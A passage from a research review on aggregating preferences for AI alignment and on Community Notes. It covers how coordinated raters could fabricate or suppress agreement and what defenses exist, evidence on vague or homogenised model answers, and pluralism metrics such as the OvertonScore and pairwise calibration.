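Using the median also gives up much of the protection that maximin was meant to provide. If 60% of annotators slightly prefer warm answers and 40% strongly dislike them, the median weight is positive and the model learns to be warm. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that their method approaches the best average reward as the number of annotators grows, but the proof relies on the median being close to the average. That is reasonable when opinions are spread evenly around the average, but not when a minority feels much more strongly than the majority.

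Other researchers have proposed paying annotators in ways that reward honesty, which Kleine Buening and colleagues consider impractical in many real settings. Most of this work is theoretical. The risk of manipulation depends on who gives the feedback. A paid annotator who sees a few random comparisons has little chance of steering a model, but the chance is much better for an organized group in a public consultation, where everyone knows how the votes will count.

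### Fabricated agreement in Community Notes

Exaggeration is less useful on Community Notes, where a rating has only three levels and support from one side isn't enough to publish a note. But someone who controls several accounts could abuse bridging in a different way. The algorithm infers raters' viewpoints from their past ratings, so that person could make the accounts look like opponents and then have them support the same note, which the algorithm would count as support from both sides.

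Selvam and colleagues, a team from Stanford and X, used X's public data to calculate how many added ratings would push each recent unpublished note over the publication threshold. Among notes that scored below the median, up to 10.7% would have crossed the threshold with fewer than ten coordinated ratings. This assumes that the accounts giving those ratings could appear to hold any viewpoint found among real raters. The figure was 7.0% with the narrower range of viewpoints that the team's simulated accounts achieved.

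Manipulation was easier for notes that already had enough support to be close to the publication threshold. Adding fewer than ten ratings would have pushed 27% to 32% of all notes below the threshold over it, but none of those that scored low enough to count as unhelpful. The same approach could also remove a published note, often with only a handful of ratings.

The team ran these calculations offline and did not manipulate any notes on X. They tested only the core scoring formula, without X's other safeguards, and assumed nobody else would rate the note in response. In practice, a newly published note attracts more ratings, which can push it back below the threshold. But their method did not always find the smallest number of ratings needed, so some notes may be easier to manipulate than they estimated. Four of the seven researchers work on Community Notes for X. X added a new defense before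 they published the results.

They also found that a "not helpful" rating can sometimes raise a note's score. The algorithm uses how a note's ratings vary across viewpoints to estimate how a rater in the middle would judge it. If nearly all of a note's supporters are moderately left-wing and someone further left rejects it, the ratings seem to improve toward the center, so the estimate can go up. Laprevotte shows that a supportive rating can also lower a note's score, particularly if it comes from someone whose viewpoint matches the note's.

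These effects are a problem even if nobody exploits them, because honest raters can't be sure their ratings will count in the direction they intend. Under the precedent rule that Laprevotte proposes, another supportive rating can never cause the system to reject a note it would otherwise publish.

### Suppressed agreement

A group needs less disguise to block a note than to publish one, because its members can simply reject it. Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025) simulated this in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* by running X's published algorithm on artificial ratings. Each dataset had 20,000 notes, 10,750 raters and about 1.8 million ratings, in proportions that matched X's data. Because the researchers had set each note's true helpfulness, they could count the algorithm's mistakes.

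In one set of simulations, dishonest raters rejected helpful notes that leaned in one direction and rated everything else honestly. This began to affect results once these raters made up about 5% of all raters. At about 20%, the algorithm published none of the helpful notes they targeted, while notes on the other side were unaffected. The share of all targeted notes that it published fell from around 20% to around 1%.

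The number of dishonest raters needed also depended on how the honest ones behaved. When honest raters were polarized or rated notes from only one side, as few as 5% dishonest raters could block 90% of the helpful notes they targeted. In the most favorable conditions, it took 19%.

In other simulations, the dishonest raters rejected every helpful note regardless of its leaning, without coordinating. Once they exceeded about 12% of raters, every note the algorithm published was unhelpful. The filter that removes people whose ratings often differ from the results worked well when there were few dishonest raters, but above that threshold they changed the results so much that their own ratings matched the results.

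These percentages come from artificial data and would be hard to reach across all of X. The simulations were modeled on a dataset with over 1.1 million raters, so 5% would be nearly 58,000 accounts. But the simulations scattered the dishonest raters at random, while a real group can concentrate on a few posts, where each note may have only a few dozen ratings. A small campaign could therefore succeed on those posts.

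Indicator's *Inside a pro-Conservative influence operation on Community Notes* describes what may be the first documented case of coordinated manipulation of Community Notes. During the 2024 UK election, five accounts worked together to remove notes from 84 tweets by Prime Minister Rishi Sunak and others linked to the Conservative Party. They voted against 97% of the corrective notes on those tweets and posted their own notes saying no correction was needed, sometimes in identical words. Two of the accounts were active almost only during the election.

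An unusually high share of the notes on these tweets lost their "helpful" status. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that the five accounts were responsible, since other Conservative supporters may have rejected the same notes. Indicator could not establish who ran the accounts. It found that their objections were sometimes correct and some of their attempts failed.

Allegations about other campaigns have weaker support. In *‘Block Community Notes We Don’t Like’* (2024), the conservative outlet The Federalist accused Kamala Harris's presidential campaign of using a server on the chat platform Discord to organize volunteers against notes on its posts. Legal Insurrection, another conservative outlet, repeated the accusation in *Harris-Walz Campaign Pushes Volunteers to Manipulate X’s Community Notes* and reported that Elon Musk, X's owner, had said the company was investigating.

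Volunteers who reject notes about their own candidate may sincerely think the notes are unfair. Their ratings can look the same as those of people who reject notes they know are accurate, which makes it difficult to stop manipulation without also silencing honest partisans.

### Defenses and their costs

X's newest defense recalculates each note's score using only ratings that X requested from contributors, leaving out those from people who sought out the note. X withholds the note if the result differs too much from the score from all ratings. Coordinated accounts can't choose which notes X will ask them to rate. Selvam and colleagues estimate that if X sampled 1% of raters for each note, an attacker would need about 100 times as many accounts.

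This defense keeps the system open to everyone, and Selvam and colleagues expect it to cause little delay. But a small sample's score can differ from the full score by chance, so the defense may sometimes hold back a good note. X also uses the sample only to stop notes from appearing, so it doesn't help a note that coordinated raters have suppressed. X could use the same comparison to identify notes that score much higher with the sample than with everyone else.

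X also looks for accounts whose ratings are suspiciously similar. It can discard their ratings or check how much a note's score changes without them. A separate check recalculates scores without the most active 0.1% of raters. These methods work better against groups that act together repeatedly than against a single attempt. They may also discount people who agree because they share an opinion, and the most active raters include many of the volunteers the system depends on.

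Truong and colleagues suggest watching for a sudden fall in the number of published notes from one side, which could be a sign of coordinated suppression. But the algorithm becomes worse at estimating a note's leaning when many raters are dishonest, so X would need an independent way to classify the notes. The researchers also recommend encouraging people to rate notes from all sides, which made the simulated system harder to disrupt.

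Requiring more ratings or a higher score would make both honest and fabricated agreement harder to reach. Laprevotte says the current requirement for many ratings already guards against low-effort coordinated support but delays good notes. Laprevotte also says Meta has concluded that its own version is too slow and too vulnerable to manipulation to expand to more countries. Fixing either problem can make the other worse. Stricter identity checks would make fake accounts more expensive without slowing the ratings, but they would exclude some legitimate contributors.

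Secrecy is another possible defense, but it also makes it harder for outsiders to find weaknesses and check repairs. X publishes its code and, after 48 hours, its ratings, which helps potential manipulators as well as researchers. Selvam and colleagues used that data to find the weakness, and outsiders could check whether the repair works. Truong and colleagues could not test the systems run by Meta and TikTok, because neither company provides access to its data or algorithm. A closed system may be just as vulnerable without anyone outside the company knowing.

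Developers can also limit the damage by giving each group power in proportion to its size. Under the proportional veto, the 5% group in the first example can't block Y, whatever it reports. With 100 answers to choose from, it could rule out only a few. But a small group with a serious complaint then has no more power than one that is pretending to have one.

Such a limit is most useful where the system infers groups from people's behavior, as MaxMin-RLHF and Polis do. In these systems, a few people who coordinate could appear as a separate group and have as much influence as a group of thousands. A proportional rule would prevent this only if the developer checked identities, because someone who can open 100 accounts can make a group look larger than it is.

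## Whether broadly approved answers say less

Even if everyone reports their views honestly, a rule that rewards approval from opposing groups may select answers that say very little. Critics call such answers bland, but they can be lacking in three different ways. Suppose a user asks whether the minimum wage should rise. A system could give a vague answer, such as that workers deserve fair pay. It could leave out unusual views by presenting the common arguments on both sides but not the case for abolishing the minimum wage. It could also give no answer.

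### Which rule risks which loss

Vagueness is mainly a risk of rules that let any group's disapproval count heavily against an answer, such as maximin and maximum equal approval. Suppose two equally large groups rate the statement "workers deserve fair pay" at 0.65. Adding "so the minimum wage should rise to $20" raises approval to 0.85 in one group and lowers it to 0.50 in the other. A developer who maximizes average approval would keep the addition because the average rises to 0.675, but one who uses maximin would remove it because the lowest score falls to 0.50. If a developer edits a whole text using maximin, only claims that no group objects to will remain.

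Ovadya and Thorburn raise a similar concern about social media, where rewarding approval from diverse people might encourage shallow posts such as cat memes. *AI and the Future of Digital Public Squares* (2024) warns that bridging systems built on language models could promote generic content with broad appeal and little substance, though both concerns are predictions rather than measured effects.

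Maximin does not inherently favor vague statements. If a concrete compromise, such as tying the minimum wage to local prices, scored 0.72 and 0.70, it would beat "workers deserve fair pay" under either rule. The result depends on whether the candidates include such a compromise and whether people prefer it to a platitude.

Maximizing average approval is more likely than maximin to leave out unusual views. Suppose 3% of users want to abolish the minimum wage. Adding a sentence that presents their case raises their approval of the answer by 0.30, but the extra length lowers everyone else's by 0.02. Average approval falls by about 0.01, so the sentence would be cut. Maximin would keep it if the 3% counted as a group and were the least satisfied. Maximin risks vagueness, but it can prevent such omissions, though only for groups that the developer has recognized.

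Thresholds can leave people with no answer. Community Notes publishes nothing about a post if no note reaches the required score. *Community Notes* (2025), a study of the system across languages, points out that bridging may neglect claims that are verifiable but contentious. A rule without a threshold can also leave people with no answer if silence is one of the options. In the earlier example of minimax approval voting, a single objector was enough to produce an empty statement.

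### Evidence on vague wording

Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026), in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, tested whether vague statements win wider support. They expected this because people who disagree about details can all endorse a text that leaves the details out. They measured ambiguity by how much readers disagree about what a text implies in particular cases. Each case scores 4x(1 − x), where x is the share of judgments in which readers said the policy permits the action, and the text's score is the average over all cases. An even split scores 1, a nine-to-one split scores 0.36, and unanimity scores 0.

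The researchers used language models to generate the cases and simulate the readers. They scored statements from four Polis consultations, one on ride-hailing in Taiwan and three on climate policy in Austria, and found that vaguer statements did not reliably have higher max-min agreement. They also scored Habermas Machine statements from groups that began with members on both sides of the issue. In these groups, fewer people strongly agreed with the vaguer statements, and more slightly agreed or were neutral. The share who disagreed changed little, so vague wording did not seem to win over opponents.

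Like Polis, a rule that only counts who agrees would treat slight and strong agreement alike, so it would miss most of this lost enthusiasm. A rule based on average ratings would penalize vagueness more.

These results are limited. In a test on 20 university speech policies, scores from simulated readers correlated at only 0.48 with scores from real people. Dong and colleagues did not adjust for statement length. Nobody had repeatedly rewritten the Polis statements to raise their lowest approval, a process that should create the most pressure toward vagueness.

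Participants' comments in the PARETO study give some idea of what people find missing from balanced answers. Stray and colleagues used a language model to sort the comments by the reasons people gave. The table shows how often people mentioned each reason when they rated an answer very high ("liked") or very low ("disliked").

| Reason | Default answers | One-sided answers | Balanced answers |
|---|---|---|---|
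| Liked: explains real-world effects | 25% | 33% | 16% |
| Liked: takes a reasoned position | 20% | 26% | 9% |
| Liked: gives evidence | 10% | 5% | 3% |
| Disliked: generic or canned | 15% | 12% | 18% |
| Disliked: unclear or incoherent | 10% | 6% | 20% |
| Disliked: false balance | 6% | 7% | 10% |

The complaints about generic text make balanced answers look worse than they were, because people rated only 4% of balanced answers very low, compared with 7% of default answers and 14% of one-sided ones. As a share of all ratings, these complaints come to about 0.7% for balanced answers, 1% for default answers and 1.7% for one-sided answers. But the researchers sorted only the comments that came with very high or very low ratings, and someone who finds an answer bland might well give it a middling rating.

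People who liked balanced answers were less likely to mention evidence or practical effects, which suggests that these answers were weaker on both. Each answer was only about 150 words, so presenting two sides left less room to develop either.

There is less evidence about group statements. Outside raters found the Habermas Machine's statements more informative than those of human mediators, but the mediators were also writing for agreement, so the comparison doesn't show how much information is lost by seeking it. None of these studies compared how informative the winning texts were under different rules. Researchers could do this by scoring quality separately from support. *Agora* (2026), a project for teaching people to find consensus, scores them separately, and its scoring guide gives "the wage should be fair" as an example of a statement that may have high support but low quality.

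### How similar AI answers already are

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, studied more than 70 language models and found that their answers to open-ended requests were very similar. They collected 50 answers from each model to each of 100 requests and measured how similar the answers were in meaning, on a scale where 1 means identical. In 79% of cases, the average similarity among one model's answers to a request was above 0.8. Average similarity between different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two of Alibaba's Qwen models produced word for word the same motto for a self-help page.

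Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that these figures are hard to interpret without a suitable comparison. Two answers to the same request can express different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, and still have a similarity of about 0.7. Between 20% and 32% of such pairs exceeded 0.8, so that score is less extreme than it looks beside the similarity of about 0.11 between answers to unrelated requests. Pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so an effect remains, though it is smaller than it first appeared.

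Schaeffer and colleagues also asked 15 newer models for metaphors about time, and 80.5% of the 750 answers compared time to a river. People have made the same comparison since antiquity, and neither team has a usable set of human answers to show whether models make it more often than people do. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect one online but suspected that AI had written most of the submissions.

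Before building their Community Alignment dataset, Zhang and colleagues ran a survey that is better evidence that the range is too narrow, because it compared the models' English answers with people's preferences. The answers matched only 41% of those preferences. Making the models choose words more randomly did not reliably widen the range of values.

### Whether pooled training is the cause

Training on pooled preferences can turn a modest majority into near-uniformity. If 60% of annotators prefer answer P to answer Q, the reward model scores P about 0.41 points higher. Suppose the original model gives both answers equally often and training penalizes drift from that model with a weight of 0.1. The best policy then gives P about e^(0.41/0.1), or 58 times, as often as Q, which is 98% of the time. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*,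 call this amplification of majority views "preference collapse".

However, the collapse comes from maximizing a single score, so it would also happen if that score measured broad acceptability. A model trained that way might give better-liked answers, but it would still give nearly the same one each time.

Pooling also can't be the whole explanation, because some views are missing from the comparisons before any rule combines them. Zhang and colleagues tested four common methods for adapting a model to people's preferences. All four struggled to learn preferences for traditional values or for economic and physical security from ordinary data, even when 21 models had written the candidate answers. The methods did much better when a single model had written four deliberately different answers.

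Refusals also narrow the range of views that models express. *POW* (2025), an audit of the political positions that models will argue for, found that most models would not or could not make the case for authoritarian views, or for views that were both economically right-wing and socially liberal.

Some of the apparent narrowing may be harmless. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (2024) attributes the loss of diversity after this kind of training largely to models producing less irrelevant text and writing longer answers that combine what the original model would have spread over several. A model that gives the same answer every time may still present several views within that answer.

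Trying to please one person can narrow a model's answers, much as seeking wide approval does. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* reports that models covered fewer views once a user had revealed a belief.

Jiang and colleagues don't establish what causes the sameness, but they suggest shared training data and contamination from AI-written text as possible causes. To isolate the effect of the training target, researchers would have to train copies of one model on the same candidates and comparisons, change only the target, and measure the range of views in the results. None of these studies did this. Today's models are also weak evidence against aiming for broad acceptability, because standard training doesn't aim for it.

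### Answers that cover the range of views

One alternative is to reward an answer for the number of views it represents. *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* (Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) measures this with the OvertonScore. In the study, 1,208 people in the United States each received three of 60 questions. They wrote their own view, rated how well eight models' answers represented it, and voted on other participants' views. The researchers used the votes to sort people into opinion groups, much as Polis does. An answer covers a group's view if the group's average rating is at least 4 out of 5 ("mostly represented"). A model's OvertonScore is the share of views it covers, averaged over the questions.

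The researchers found six views on gun control. An answer that represented only two of them, support for stricter laws (61% of participants) and a mixed position (5%), would score 2/6, or 0.33. A second version of the score weights each view by the share of participants who hold it, and would give the same answer 0.66.

Under this target, an answer that satisfies five of six groups and infuriates the last scores 0.83, whereas under maximin its score would depend only on the last group. A writer gains by stating another group's view clearly, and has less reason than under maximin to remove a claim because someone dislikes it.

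The eight models scored between 0.35 and 0.41. Counting a view as covered if any of the eight answers covered it raised the score to only 0.69. On the weighted version, the models averaged 0.48, less than the 0.52 they would have earned by covering just the largest group's view on every question. This result is hard to reconcile with the idea that models simply repeat majority opinion, though it may partly reflect noise, since people who share a view don't always agree on whether an answer represents it.

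Poole-Dayan and colleagues also found that models people saw as more politically neutral tended to cover fewer views (correlation −0.41). A generic centrist answer can seem neutral and still leave most people feeling unrepresented. But the comparison included only seven models and 15 questions, and with so few models, a correlation of that size could easily be due to chance.

A high coverage score doesn't guarantee a good answer. Wu and Bodhwani point out that a response can be diverse and still include views that the relevant population doesn't hold. A popular false belief could also count as a reasonable view, because a view qualifies if there is suggestive evidence for it or if large numbers of people agree with it. Coverage therefore needs a separate check for accuracy, as maximum equal approval does.

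### Several statements, or several reward models

Fish and colleagues developed generative social choice, which aims to produce a set of statements that together represent a population, rather than fit every view into one text. According to Low and colleagues, it guarantees that the statements represent people's free-form opinions proportionally. With 100 people and five statements, for example, a group of about 20 like-minded people should have a statement that represents their view.

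No single statement in the set has to please everyone, so each can be specific. The method in *Generative Social Choice* (2025), a follow-up paper, identifies a group of people, then has a language model write an opinion for them. The researchers instruct the model to write "a single, clear stance" with a very high level of detail, and not to list several viewpoints. They also set a minimum length to exclude statements too short to be meaningful.

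A set of statements works better for reporting public opinion than for making a decision, because a group that has to issue one text can't adopt five conflicting ones. That text could still describe the conflict. Revel and Pénigaud suggest that AI summaries of public opinion should include irreconcilable tensions and people's reasons alongside areas of consensus.

Halpern and colleagues propose keeping annotators' disagreement in the reward models. They train several reward models and give each a weight. For any two answers, the total weight of the reward models that score the first higher should match the share of annotators who prefer it, a property they call **pairwise calibration**. If 70% of annotators prefer P to Q, reward models with 70% of the weight should score P higher. The method doesn't require knowing who made which comparison.

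Finding a perfectly calibrated set is computationally hard even for one prompt, but a good approximation doesn't take many reward models. The number needed grows at most in proportion to 1/ε, where ε is the average squared error (0.01 for a typical error of 10 percentage points). Halving the typical error therefore takes up to four times as many reward models. In experiments, the researchers' sets matched annotators' preferences better than any single reward model could.

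Each reward model then trains its own version of the language model. The system can let users pick a version, choose one at random in proportion to the weights, or collect answers from all of them. It can show those answers side by side or merge them into one consensus statement, although merging brings back the risk of vague wording. With random choice, minority views still appear, but each user sees only one view at a time.

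The reward models may not correspond to real groups of people. Suppose half of annotators prefer a religious answer to one prompt and half prefer a blunt answer to another. Without knowing who chose what, nobody can tell whether these are the same people, so a reward model could combine tastes that few people share. Halpern and colleagues also prove that developers can remove the reward models that differ most from the population with only a limited loss of calibration. This guards against extreme behavior but can remove the most unusual views, which the method was supposed to help preserve.

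### When fuller answers lose approval

Stray and colleagues reply that covering more views can lower approval, because some people object to seeing their opponents' position and longer answers are harder to read. They say the OvertonScore, by contrast, always improves when an answer includes more perspectives. This overstates the difference, because the OvertonScore depends on whether people feel represented. If a 150-word answer covers six views, each gets about 25 words, and some people may not feel represented by so few.

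The PARETO comments give the reply some support. Among people who liked a balanced answer, 72% praised its clarity and concision, compared with 82% for default answers and 87% for one-sided ones. But the answers were all about the same length, and the balanced ones presented only two sides, so the study can't show how approval changes as an answer covers more views.

Developers could consider both approval and coverage by requiring a minimum approval of, say, 0.60 from each side and then choosing the answer that covers the most views. An answer that explained four positions and scored 0.62 and 0.64 would then beat one that explained two and scored 0.69 with both sides. Approval would be 0.07 lower on one side and 0.05 lower on the other, similar to the PARETO study, where balance lowered each side's approval by an average of 0.06.
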